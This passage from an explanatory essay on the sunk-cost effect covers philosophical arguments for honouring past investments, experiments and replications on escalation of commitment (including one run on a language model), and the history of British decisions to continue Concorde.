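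This is a good reason to buy the ticket on Friday, and buying it fits the standard view, since its purpose is to change what happens later. It is less clearly a reason for her to go on Saturday. Doody points out that Nozick shows the benefit of having the tendency, which doesn't show that there is anything good about a particular act that results from it. The philosopher David Steele criticised Nozick largely on this ground.

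Binding oneself also makes sense only for someone who wants to act a certain way however she feels later. Doody contrasts two people with opera tickets. One bought hers to force herself to go, and the other bought hers to have the option. The second was betting that she would feel like going, and if she doesn't, she has lost the bet. Doody thinks Britain and France made this kind of bet with Concorde, because they wanted the aircraft only if it would pay. Most moonshots are bets too. Their funders want the result if it proves reachable and worth the money, and a commitment to continue despite bad evidence defeats that purpose.

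Organisations can be tempted, for example, to take money from a long-term programme to improve one year's accounts. Long contracts and protected budgets guard against this, and they can include an exception for bad results. A board could instead spend heavily at the start so that later boards hesitate to cancel, but this relies on those boards mistakenly counting sunk costs as a reason to continue. It is also much the same as the nuclear executive's plan, which would have bound other people.

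A milder case for sticking to a decision applies when people cannot rank their options because their preferences are incomplete. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes work by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie on such people. Once they have chosen, keeping to the choice gives them consistency and stability. This applies to organisations as well, because repeated changes of direction cost money and confuse staff. A funder therefore has a reason not to reopen a close decision every few months, but this does not justify continuing a programme that is now clearly worse than the alternative.

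### Making past efforts count

The philosopher Thomas Kelly challenges the standard view more deeply in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Later events can change the significance of what happened in the past, even though they can't change what happened. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes, Kelly says that a person might prefer that other people's sacrifices for a valuable goal "not be in vain". Because of those sacrifices, someone with that preference has an additional reason to pursue the goal.

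Kauppinen develops the idea with the case of Jerry, a lawyer and former addict who can work with immigrants or with young people who have drug problems, and would be equally happy and useful in either job. The second job would turn his lost years into experience that helps others, and Kauppinen thinks this gives him a reason to take it. On this account, a past investment is sunk only if nothing the person does now or later can noticeably change its value for them. The price of an unwanted concert ticket is sunk, but years of work towards a worthwhile aim may not be.

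Supporters of the standard view could reply that Jerry simply prefers a future in which his past has been useful. Formal decision theory permits this, because it requires only that preferences be coherent. But it also permits a person to prefer using a ticket to wasting it, so acting on sunk costs would no longer count as a fallacy. Kauppinen therefore argues that rational preferences also need good reasons behind them. The dispute is over whether the fate of past efforts can be such a reason, or whether people merely have feelings about it.

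Kelly's argument is dangerous as a stopping rule because it adds a term to the formula that grows with past spending, so each expensive failure strengthens the case for continuing. Suppose finishing would redeem past spending, and this is worth r dollars for each dollar spent. If the funder has spent $9 billion and would lose a further $1 billion by finishing, it should continue if r is more than about 11 cents. If it then spends another $2 billion without progress, and the remaining cost is still $2 billion, r only has to be more than about 9 cents.

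Weatherson asks which past actions deserve redeeming. His example is the Boston Red Sox baseball team, which kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear he would not justify his $5 million salary. Kelly often writes of sacrifices, and spending money from a research budget hardly seems to be one. Patients who took risks in a drug trial have a better claim. Even they would gain nothing from a programme that cannot reach its target, and continuing it may expose new patients to the same risks for nothing.

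Kauppinen's argument concerns a person's own good, so it is hard to apply to an organisation, which has no life to improve. Kelly's concern for other people's sacrifices applies more easily, because an organisation can owe something to its volunteers and staff. It may be able to meet that obligation without continuing the project. Jerry redeems his past through a new aim, and a laboratory can likewise publish its data or pass its methods to another group. For a funder spending other people's money, Kelly's argument can justify a modest extra cost to finish something useful, but not an open-ended search.

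### Hiding a lost bet

Doody's argument starts from the wish to tell a life story without evident mistakes. He says people suffer "diachronic misfortune" when their decisions over time leave them worse off, by their own standards, than other decisions would have. This can happen even to someone who made no error.

If the owner of the $100 opera ticket stays home, she has plainly done worse than if she had never bought it, but if she goes, other people may believe she wanted to go all along. A camper who rents an expensive raincoat feels no need to wear it in sunshine, because the weather has already made it obvious that the raincoat was not needed.

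Doody thinks the wish for a flattering story is reasonable because people depend on cooperation. They choose partners on little information and prefer those who seem predictable and successful. He suggests, in what he calls a speculative account, that social evolution has led people to want such a story for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweetness even without calories. In a related paper, Doody argues that a person with this wish is still choosing the option with the best prospects, given everything she now cares about. His argument is therefore compatible with the standard view, as long as that view places no limit on what she may care about.

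Doody concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone who mainly wants to make money, as business textbooks assume. His argument for honouring them is weaker still for an organisation that spends other people's money. Its funders need to know when a project has failed, and a manager who continues in order to hide the loss keeps that from them. Doody's account may explain why the manager continues, but it cannot justify spending the funders' money that way.

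The same wish can also lead a manager to stop too early. Doody describes a person who buys an old house to renovate and resell, just before prices fall. Finishing the work would lose less than selling at once, but experiments suggest that people in this position feel pressure to sell. He suggests that selling hides the mistake better, because outsiders cannot easily tell how the renovation would have turned out. In the example where spending another $2 billion would produce a result worth $3 billion, finishing would let everyone compare the $11 billion total cost with the $3 billion result. A manager who wanted to avoid that comparison might cancel a programme worth finishing.

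## Experiments on why people continue failing projects

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how often and why people count past spending when making decisions, mostly by asking them to imagine a failing project and decide whether to put more money into it. Early experiments found large effects, but attempts to repeat them have had mixed results.

### The founding experiments

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play the finance chief of a company in trouble. The company had $10 million to develop either its consumer or its industrial products. Some students chose between the two, while others read that someone else had already chosen. Half the students then read that, five years later, the chosen product line had become profitable while the other still lost money, and half read the reverse. Finally, all the students divided another $20 million between the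 two lines.

Students gave a failing product line far more money if they had chosen it themselves, according to Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*. A failing product line can sometimes deserve more money, but who chose it doesn't affect whether it does, so the comparison isolates the effect of personal responsibility. It does not isolate the sunk-cost effect, because the company had already spent $10 million in every version of the experiment.

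In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly varied how much people paid for season tickets at Ohio University's theatre. The first 60 buyers paid either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. The researchers excluded six people who had bought as couples and collected the others' colour-coded tickets after each performance. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those with the $2 discount and 3.29 for those with the $7 discount. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

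This experiment followed real behaviour for months, which few experiments on sunk costs do, but its evidence is weak. Price had no statistically significant effect across the whole season. The difference in the first half was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, and each group had fewer than 20 people. The $7 discount reduced attendance no more than the $2 discount, although buyers who got the larger discount had paid much less for their tickets.

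The effect was much larger in an imagined case. Participants imagined being president of an airline company that had nearly finished a $10 million project to build an aircraft invisible to radar when a rival began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Most chose to spend the last 10% of the money anyway. When other participants considered the same aircraft as a new proposal, few wanted to build it.

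| Version of the question | Readers who chose to spend |
|---|---|
| Reader is president, project 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Reader is president, new proposal costing $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Reader is president, new proposal costing $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Reader judges another company, project 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| Reader judges another company, new proposal costing $1 million | 2 of 37 (5%) |

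In another test, readers who were told the aircraft was nearly finished gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among readers considering a new proposal. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism made people continue or people became optimistic because they had decided to continue.

Arkes and Blumer's ski trip experiment is weaker evidence for the effect of sunk costs. People imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 people, 33 chose the $100 trip, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to its larger sunk cost. But when other people imagined winning a free choice between the two trips, 44 of 86 chose the $100 trip. They had spent nothing, so some of them may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality.

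### Rival explanations

Staw's work suggests that people continue failing projects out of self-justification. Stopping a project they chose means admitting a mistake, and they can put that off by investing more. Answers to the aircraft question partly support this, since the share of readers willing to finish the project fell from 85% to 64% when the company was no longer their own. But most readers were still willing to finish it when they had no decision of their own to defend.

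Responsibility is also hard to separate from preference, because people usually choose the project they like better. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009 that this preference makes people continue, and in their experiments it fully accounted for the effect of responsibility. Sleesman and colleagues pooled earlier studies in a 2012 meta-analysis, found only a small effect of preference, and concluded that it could not explain the effect of responsibility. They also found no more escalation in studies where participants had made the first choice themselves than in studies that assigned it to them. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) points out that this result is also a problem for the self-justification explanation. The distinction matters for research projects because a scientist's preference, unlike a wish to save face, may rest on knowledge that an outsider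 lacks.

Arkes and Blumer favoured a simpler explanation, that people dislike appearing wasteful. They asked readers to imagine owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A bankrupt competitor then offered a better press for $10,000. Of the readers who imagined buying trucks, 77% accepted, compared with 53% of those who imagined buying a press. The better press would have improved both groups' printing by the same proportion, but it would have made the second group's new press useless. A laboratory could make the same mistake by refusing a cheap new method because it has just paid for an expensive machine.

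Most people do not seem to feel this aversion when the stakes are trivial. In Arkes and Blumer's version of the frozen-meal question, 66 of 89 people had no preference and 21 chose the more expensive meal.

Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, which the economist Richard Thaler applied to sunk costs in 1980. In this theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who already counts a project as a large loss is therefore more willing to risk losing slightly more for a chance to win everything back.

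A simple example shows the size of the distortion. Suppose that a loss of L million dollars causes pain equal to √L, and a gain of G million dollars gives pleasure equal to √G. A manager has spent $9 million and can spend another $1 million for a chance q of a result worth $10 million. Stopping means a pain of √9, or 3. If the manager continues, success brings the total back to zero and failure leaves a loss of $10 million, so the expected pain is

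(1 − q)√10

Suppose a manager has spent $9 million on a project, and spending another $1 million would give it a probability q of returning $10 million. Suppose also that people feel a gain or loss as the square root of its size in millions. Stopping then feels like a loss of 3, while continuing feels like an average loss of (1 − q)√10. The second loss is smaller whenever q is above about 5%, so the manager continues, but the extra $1 million pays for itself on average only if q is above 10%. A newcomer who has spent nothing would gain $9 million with probability q and otherwise lose $1 million, so they accept only if 3q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above 25%. At a 7% chance, the manager wrongly continues, and at a 20% chance, the newcomer wrongly refuses.

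The two differ only in the point from which they measure gains and losses. If the manager wrote off the $9 million and treated the remaining work as a new project, they would make the same choice.

People may also continue a project because it is nearly finished. The aircraft question cannot rule this out, because the project that had already cost money was also 90% complete. Some later experiments varied spending and completion separately, and their results cast doubt on whether spending matters much by itself.

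Northcraft and Wolf objected in 1984 that participants in many experiments on persistence benefit from patience, so continuing is not necessarily a mistake. Someone waiting for a bus, for example, has good reason to keep waiting because the bus is getting closer. In the breakthrough model, by contrast, waiting brings a team no closer to success.

### How well the results have held up

FORRT's replication atlas, an open record of attempts to repeat published studies, lists two replications of Staw's experiment, one failed and one mixed. In the failed one, Białek and colleagues gave a Polish translation of Staw's case to 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to products that were doing well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave, even after bad news.

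Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because it was not part of the hypothesis and could affect how well people remembered the case. Dropping it may have affected the results, because defending a choice in writing may be part of what commits people to it. Real project leaders constantly have to defend their choices this way.

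The mixed result comes from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), who studied whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. The first of their two experiments found no evidence that the result persists over time. Older attempts to reproduce Staw's finding also produced conflicting results. One found escalation in simulated management decisions, another found none in marketing decisions, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones.

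The most recent test is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. The researchers preregistered their replications, recording their plans before collecting data. The results partially supported Staw's findings on responsibility.

The effect of responsibility may depend on whether people can really lose something. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) adapted Staw's design to the standard methods of experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the first investment and the news meant a financial loss.

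Experiments with real money have also found that people are more likely to continue when they are responsible for the earlier investment. In the first experiment in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, 51 people played 100 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer for a bonus of up to €7.80. They could pay to see each further card or quit the round. In half the rounds, the computer placed the early bets for them. Players were more likely to continue after bets they had made themselves. In the paper's later experiments, players also continued more often when they had preferred the initial investment, and when the game presented results as losses instead of gains.

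The same influences affected how often players quit too early. They were more likely to abandon a promising hand if someone else had placed the early bets, if they had not favoured those bets, or if the game presented results as gains. Removing the causes of escalation may therefore lead an organisation to abandon some good projects.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) provides the clearest evidence for the sunk-cost effect itself. The researchers paid people online to count letters in blocks of Latin text. Those who did well earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10, then received an unexpected offer to exchange it for one with a 20% chance of the same prize. Nobody who wanted more money had a reason to refuse, but 23% of the 268 people who had earned a ticket kept the worse one.

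Ronayne and colleagues also gave the worse ticket to 197 people who had done no work for it, and 7% kept it, possibly because people often value things more simply because they own them. The share was 16 percentage points higher among people who had worked for the ticket, and that difference appears to come from the work. Even so, more than three-quarters of them made the better choice. Effort may not have this effect in every setting, since Bogdanov et al. (2026) report that a series of direct replications failed to confirm an earlier sunk-cost effect for mental effort.

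The evidence for waste aversion has held up moderately well. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 and confirmed two of them. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

The standard scenarios may not all measure the same thing. In *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025), researchers at the University of Wrocław gave sets of them to 395 people. If the scenarios measured a single tendency, someone who honoured sunk costs in one would usually do so in the others, but the answers were only weakly related. Omega, a measure of how consistently a set of questions measures one thing, was 0.57 for seven scenarios from Arkes and Blumer and no higher than 0.2 for a more varied set of twelve. An acceptable value is 0.7 to 0.8.

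Ronayne and colleagues, by contrast, found a single underlying tendency in their set of eight scenarios. They had selected these from 18 candidates using a statistical method that favours questions with related answers, so some agreement was to be expected. Low consistency across scenarios means that a person's answer about a ski trip is a poor guide to how that person would manage a research programme, but it does not disprove a scenario's average effect.

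Some researchers have found the opposite of the sunk-cost effect. Heath argued in 1995 that people with a fixed budget for an activity may feel they have already spent enough and then invest too little. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) found that the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical scenarios but did the reverse in a task that measured their behaviour.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's design on o4-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Acting alone after a bad result, the model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice and $5.18 million if it had not, the reverse of Staw's result. But when two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only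 advised. The model also gave most of the money to a failing division when the prompt described an executive who had championed it for 20 years and held stock options tied to it. Those options gave the executive a personal reason to continue, so that result is weak evidence of bias. Newer models may behave differently.

### What reduces escalation

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, found that senior executives had a strong tendency to stay committed to failing new products, and tested ways to reduce it. Giving executives better information had little effect, as did asking them to set their own stopping rule at launch. The most effective methods were committing them in advance to a rule set for them and bringing in a new person to make the decision. Bringing in a new person worked marginally better, but neither method eliminated the bias.

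Given these results, it may not be enough for a team to write down its own kill criteria, because people who choose their own stopping conditions can choose lenient ones or find reasons to set them aside. An organisation would do better to have someone outside the team set the criteria, or at least approve them. Such criteria would be harder to write for a long research programme than for the product launches in the experiment, where sales figures arrive quickly.

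Training and careful thought are less reliable remedies. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to students who had learned about sunk costs in an economics course that semester. A third of them chose the $100 trip, almost the same share as psychology students who had never studied economics. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises an experiment by Roeth and colleagues in which deciding rationally instead of intuitively increased escalation among people with negative feelings. Ronayne and colleagues found that people who were good at overriding a tempting wrong answer were less prone to the sunk-cost effect, but Białek and colleagues found no such link with escalation.

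A new decision maker has no earlier choice to defend, but may still feel bound by what other people have invested. In a 2018 study by Olivola, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. But Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people escalated their commitment less to goals they had inherited than to goals they had set themselves. A newcomer may also stop too readily, as the poker experiments suggest. Any decision maker, new or not, may lose some trust by stopping, as Dorison and colleagues found.

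Managers also carry lessons from one project to the next. Nickel and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers to test how an earlier mistake affected their decision about whether to continue a later failing project. The earlier mistake was either keeping a project that failed or dropping one that later proved promising.

An earlier mistake changed what managers expected to regret, which affected whether they continued a new project. Those who had once dropped a promising project expected more regret about stopping. This made them more likely to continue the new one if they had a strong "promotion focus", meaning they think mainly about ideals and possible gains. Those who had kept a failing project expected more regret about continuing and were more willing to stop, but only if they had a weak "prevention focus", meaning they were less concerned with duties and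 avoiding losses.

After a competitor succeeds with an idea that a funder abandoned, the funder's managers may therefore keep the next weak project too long, although the earlier mistake is little guide to that project's prospects. Success can have a similar effect. Nickel and colleagues cite an experiment with 136 people in which Bragger and colleagues found that earlier success delayed exit from failing ventures, particularly when the feedback was ambiguous.

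### From a one-hour scenario to a ten-year programme

In a scenario experiment, researchers can change who made the first decision, or how much the company has spent, and keep everything else the same. In a real programme, the remaining cost is usually lower when more has been spent, and the person who started the work often knows the most about it. Experiments are therefore better than programme histories for showing that responsibility or past spending can influence a decision by itself.

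The size of the effect in real projects is less certain. The aircraft question states as a fact that the rival's product is better, but a research director seldom has such clear evidence. More ambiguous evidence leaves more room for both honest disagreement and wishful thinking. Nickel and colleagues cite Schmidt and Calantone as evidence that managers persist more with innovative projects. That is a reason to expect a stronger effect in moonshots than in routine products, but it doesn't establish how much stronger.

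The theatre-goers' sunk costs had no visible effect after six months, so money spent in the first year of a programme may have little effect on decisions in the tenth. But a programme receives new money every year and its leaders repeatedly defend it in public, which may renew their commitment each time. No experiment described here lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger. Participants also had no staff to dismiss and no career to protect, and most decided alone.

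The experiments also cannot show that most long programmes run too long. In most scenarios, continuing is clearly the worse choice, whereas a sound moonshot may look like a failure for years. The number of people who choose to finish a hopeless aircraft can't be used to estimate how many would abandon a promising one.

The experiments can help explain why arguments from past spending persuade people. In 1981, when Congress was reviewing funds for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Jeremiah Denton said that ending a project in which $1.1 billion had been invested would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer accept that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives, but they find it telling that the senators chose this argument, presumably because they expected it to be more convincing than the alternatives.

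## Concorde, which two governments considered cancelling and finished

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to develop Concorde, an airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound. It carried passengers from January 1976 to October 2003, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it. It became the standard example of the sunk-cost effect, on the assumption that the two governments kept paying because they had already spent so much.

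*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) combines British government papers with the memories of ministers, officials and engineers who met in London in 1998. Sir Philip Jones, who ran the British side of the programme in the early 1970s, told the meeting that ministers considered cancelling Concorde every three to six months. Their recorded reasons for continuing were mostly about the consequences of cancelling it.

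### The 1962 treaty

In November 1962 officials expected development to cost £150–170 million, split equally between the two governments, and told the British Cabinet that "substantially less than 170" aircraft might be sold. R. A. Butler, who chaired the committee that examined the proposal, reported that most members could not justify it on normal economic grounds. The manufacturers wanted public money to cover Britain's whole share of development, and the state airline BOAC would have preferred not to commit. Sir Peter Baldwin, then in the Cabinet Secretariat, remembered the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, settling the matter by saying he would not let President de Gaulle build the aircraft alone.

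The treaty had seven short articles. None of them set a cost limit or allowed either country to leave, and people involved gave different explanations:

- Christopher Benjamin, a private secretary at the Ministry of Aviation, once asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could begin something so large with the French on the assumption of stopping.
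- Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, heard from colleagues that the omission was deliberate because the British expected the French to back out. Tony Benn, later the minister responsible for Concorde, gave a similar account in FlightGlobal.
- Aubrey Jones, who had suggested the partnership to the French in 1959, was tired of the Treasury cancelling aircraft and thought it would find a joint project harder to cancel.

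These recollections date from decades later, and Benjamin found no explanation in the files. Like the nuclear executive who wanted to pour concrete before opponents noticed, Jones hoped to bind other people.

British lawyers thought that if Britain left unlawfully, it would have to compensate France for its losses. Suppose finishing the aircraft would cost another £200 million, split equally. By leaving, Britain would save £100 million, but France would have to pay the full £200 million and could claim the extra £100 million from Britain. Britain would then have saved nothing and would have no share in the aircraft.

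In the earlier formula for finishing or stopping, the damages are part of K, the closing cost, and they rose with C, the remaining cost. An overrun normally strengthens the case for stopping, but here it raised the cost of leaving by about as much as the cost of staying. This was true only if France would finish alone, sue and win.

### The 1964 review

In June 1964 an adviser told the Prime Minister, Alec Douglas-Home, that the "rational course" would probably be to drop Concorde. The transcript in The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister* (1964) gives the cost as "£275 Billion", a misprint for million. Ministerial answers in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, put the estimate at £275 million for 1964 (Hansard, 1974) and £280 million for July 1964 (Hansard, 1967).

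The adviser expected the two countries to have spent no more than £30–50 million by the end of the year, and thought Britain could write off its half. By his figures, Britain still had £110–125 million to pay. He advised against cancelling because the French were determined to continue and Concorde had become a symbol of modernisation in Britain. The Cabinet agreed that withdrawing was not politically feasible.

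Labour won the election that October. Ten days after taking office, it announced that it wanted to re-examine the project urgently, which the French understood to mean cancellation. Roy Jenkins, the new Minister of Aviation, doubted that Concorde would sell, but thought it foolish to confront France without consulting it first. His most senior official, Sir Richard Way, called the government's methods "a text book example of how not to do it". In January 1965 the government gave way and promised to honour the treaty.

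At the 1998 meeting, Jenkins gave several reasons for the retreat, none of which depended on what Britain had already spent. The government's lawyers had advised that Britain would lose in the international court at The Hague and might owe about £200 million. He also feared the indignity of breaking a treaty and the harm to relations with Europe, and he expected opponents to bring up the £200 million in every later argument about public spending. The government was about to cancel three military aircraft, and he thought that cancelling Concorde as well would shrink the industry too fast.

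The £200 million is more than Britain's remaining share of the cost as estimated in 1964. Jenkins may have been remembering a later figure, since the same sum appears in Cabinet minutes from 1968, or the lawyers may have expected the cost to rise.

The threat may also have been weaker than it looked. Jenkins later received strong hints, which he could not verify, that France would have accepted cancellation if Britain had held out. M. J. Michell, who worked on Concorde at the Department of Trade and Industry, came to believe from later conversations that France's lawyers had expected to lose. But Handel Davies, who dealt with French officials at the time, had no doubt that they were ready to go to court.

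### The reviews of 1966 to 1968

By June 1966 Britain had spent about £40 million on Concorde and expected to spend another £145 million before the aircraft was certified to carry passengers. Later development and contingencies would bring its share to £250 million. Sir Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, calculated that even if the manufacturers sold 150 aircraft, Britain would recover no more than about £35 million. He told the Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, that the economic case for leaving the project was "stronger than ever", but that doing so could cost nearly as much as staying.

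A year later the joint estimate had reached £550–600 million, and Trend doubted the reasons for continuing. He asked whether France would really sue. Britain was trying to join the European Economic Community, and he doubted that abandoning Concorde would make France any more opposed to its entry. "Carrying on certainly has not made it any better!" he wrote. He suggested an independent review, which might give both governments a respectable excuse to drop the aircraft together.

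Sales prospects were also uncertain. By 1967, sixteen airlines had taken 74 options, but these only reserved places in the delivery queue. Sir George Edwards of the British Aircraft Corporation called them "phoney orders". Jones remembered British officials forecasting at most 50 sales while the French still spoke of 150 to 200.

The Cabinet discussed withdrawal in January 1968. Its minutes give the cost of each choice to Britain, in round figures:

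| Choice | Further cost (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Cancel at once and pay full damages | 50 to British firms + 200 to France = 250 |
| Cancel at once and pay no damages | 50 |
| Finish the programme | 200 |
| Continue until 1969, then leave lawfully | 100 + 50 = 150 |

On these figures, cancelling at once would save £150 million if Britain paid no damages and lose £50 million if it paid them in full. If q is the chance of paying in full, cancelling is cheaper than finishing when 50 + 200q is less than 200, which means q is below 75%. The Attorney-General advised that Britain had no legal grounds for leaving, which suggests he thought the chance was high. If Michell was right about the French lawyers, the true chance may have been well below 75%.

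Some ministers wanted to cancel anyway, because the savings would come at once and the damages would not have to be paid for about three years. Others replied that cancelling on those terms amounted to a forced loan from the French.

The Cabinet chose to wait. The Attorney-General thought that Britain could leave lawfully in 1969 if Concorde had by then proved commercially hopeless. Waiting would cost £100 million but might avoid £200 million in damages, so it had option value. Benn, then Minister of Technology, proposed continuing only if Concorde won a minimum number of firm orders, which was in effect a kill criterion. That September he met his French counterpart, Jean Chamant, secretly aiming to establish a "strategy of withdrawal", according to The Independent's *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*. The two ministers agreed terms for leaving, but a joint committee of officials did not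 conclude until early 1974 that the market had virtually disappeared and the terms had been met.

### From 1970 to the 1974 Cabinet debate

When the Conservatives returned to power in 1970, officials made a strong case for cancelling Concorde, but the Cabinet did not hear all of it. According to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), a study based on government archives, the officials told the new Minister of Technology, Geoffrey Rippon, that the project was uneconomic and that scrapping it would save around £150 million. Foreign Office officials thought that withdrawing would have little effect on the talks about joining the Common Market, but Rippon's paper to the Cabinet still emphasised the need to keep France friendly.

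The Cabinet instead ended support for the BAC 3-11, a large conventional airliner, partly because it could not afford both that aircraft and Concorde. In November 1971 Lord Rothschild, head of the government's new policy review staff, called Concorde "a commercial disaster" that should never have been started. His staff still recommended continuing for political reasons. The government had just rescued Rolls-Royce, which was building the engines, and was negotiating to enter the EEC.

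Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973. Michael Heseltine, the minister for aerospace, called the project "hopeless" that year, according to BBC News' *Concorde 'hopeless'* (2005). Ken Binning, who ran the British side of the programme from 1973, remembered the Conservatives deciding to cancel it if France agreed, but they then lost office.

Benn, now Secretary of State for Industry, published the figures in March 1974. According to Hansard (1974), Britain's share of the development cost was £535 million, of which £130 million had not yet been spent. The manufacturers thought an improved version could attract enough passengers for 130 aircraft, but airlines had ordered only nine. The programme supported up to 21,000 jobs, including 9,000 in Bristol, where Benn was a member of Parliament.

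The government estimated the net cost to Britain over the next four years as follows:

| Choice | All but two aircraft sold (£ million) | Only nine sold (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop production at once | 80 | 80 |
| Finish 16 aircraft | 205 | 245 |
| Finish 19, with minor improvements | 220 | 290 |
| Build the improved version at the manufacturers' rate | 385 | 515 |

The costs of building aircraft include £90 million that state-owned British Airways would invest. All the figures leave out interest, the airline's operating losses and any damages to France. On these figures, stopping at once would have saved £125–165 million compared with finishing 16 aircraft. Damages larger than that would have made stopping more expensive than finishing, and Binning said officials still thought them likely if France sued. But the joint committee's finding had weakened any French claim, and the French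 proved less hostile than he had expected.

Eight days later the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Denis Healey, warned in his Budget speech (Hansard, 1974) against high-technology projects "unlikely to bring an economic return". Benn defended Concorde in Cabinet. Kelsey quotes him calling it the only British product "supremely better than anything else on offer in the world", and BBC News reports his warning that cancellation would upset the public more than his colleagues believed. British and French trade unions also opposed cancellation. The export case for continuing was weak, since a Treasury estimate in Hansard put the effect on the balance of payments between a £30 million loss and a £10 million gain.

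In July Wilson met the French President, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. Binning said they took 15 minutes to agree that they were honour-bound to complete 16 aircraft. They authorised no more. Stopping at 16 saved Britain £180–270 million compared with the manufacturers' plan. Kelsey calls it a masked cancellation, because planners in the mid-1960s had assumed that 150 would go into production.

### Why the estimate rose

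The development estimate for both countries rose more than sixfold in 11 years. A minister's answer from July 1974 also gives the figures in constant 1962 prices:

| Date of estimate | As quoted (£ million) | In 1962 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| 1964 | 275 | 250 |
| January 1970 | 730 | 478 |
| October 1970 | 825 | 523 |
| December 1973 | 1,065 | 575 |

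Measured from the middle of the 1962 range, the increase was about £905 million. Higher prices and changes in the value of the pound account for £490 million, or 54%. The other £415 million was a real increase, so even without these effects the aircraft cost about three and a half times the governments' first estimate. Benn attributed the real increase to design changes and to underestimating the time and effort required (Hansard, 1969).

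Nick Gardner, who prepared the programme's cost estimates, described how one change led to another. Added weight required a larger wheel, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The designers put a bulge in the wing, which increased air resistance, so the aircraft needed more fuel and a heavier structure to carry it. The extra weight required an even bigger wheel. Gardner said engineers had to redesign the aircraft completely at least twice because of its growing weight.

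Some of this was predictable. In 1967 Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation used the record of earlier aircraft to forecast Concorde's weight, cost and completion date. He predicted a weight of 400,000 pounds, and the aircraft weighed 405,000. Champion said his cost forecast was far closer to the outcome than any other he knew of. The company's managing director told him to tear up the paper but later accepted the analysis.

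### Did ministers argue from money already spent?

In the papers that Owen and Kelsey describe, ministers and their advisers seldom gave past spending as a reason to continue. The 1964 adviser treated it as money Britain could write off, and the 1968 Cabinet compared future savings with future penalties. Benn came closest to a sunk-cost argument in March 1974, when he told a member of Parliament who had asked about benefits to other industries that the "half a generation of skill, effort and craftmanship" in Concorde deserved respect.

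By Doody's test, Britain was probably not honouring a sunk cost. If it had received its half of Concorde as a gift in 1968, along with the treaty, cancelling would have led to the same damages, job losses and quarrel with France, so it would probably have continued.

Cabinet papers are imperfect evidence of motive, however, because ministers choose arguments that sound respectable. Past spending may have influenced them without appearing in the minutes. In 1970 officials warned Rippon that waiting for the 1971 flight tests would in practice commit Britain irreversibly, because so many resources would have gone into the aircraft by then. Michell remembered a constant feeling that all would be well if the programme could just get over "the next hump", which is escalation of commitment, though it comes from optimism about the remaining work.

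Fear of damages explains the decisions of 1965 to 1968 better than the 1974 decision. By then both countries' officials agreed that the market had disappeared, and the two leaders still chose to finish 16 aircraft. Jobs, public opinion and relations with France seem to have mattered more.

The treaty also made it hard for either government to be the first to propose cancellation. One government would have owed any damages to the other, so the two could have avoided them by agreeing to stop. Trend suspected in 1966 that the French might be glad to stop if they could blame the British. Jenkins thought a confidential approach in 1964 could have arranged "a quiet funeral", and that the public announcement had forced the French to defend the project. If they were right, Concorde continued partly because each government was waiting for the other to propose stopping. Henri Perrier, a French engineer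 on the programme, gave some evidence against this for 1974, when he thought more than 90% of French people opposed cancellation.

### How large the loss was, and the case for the defence

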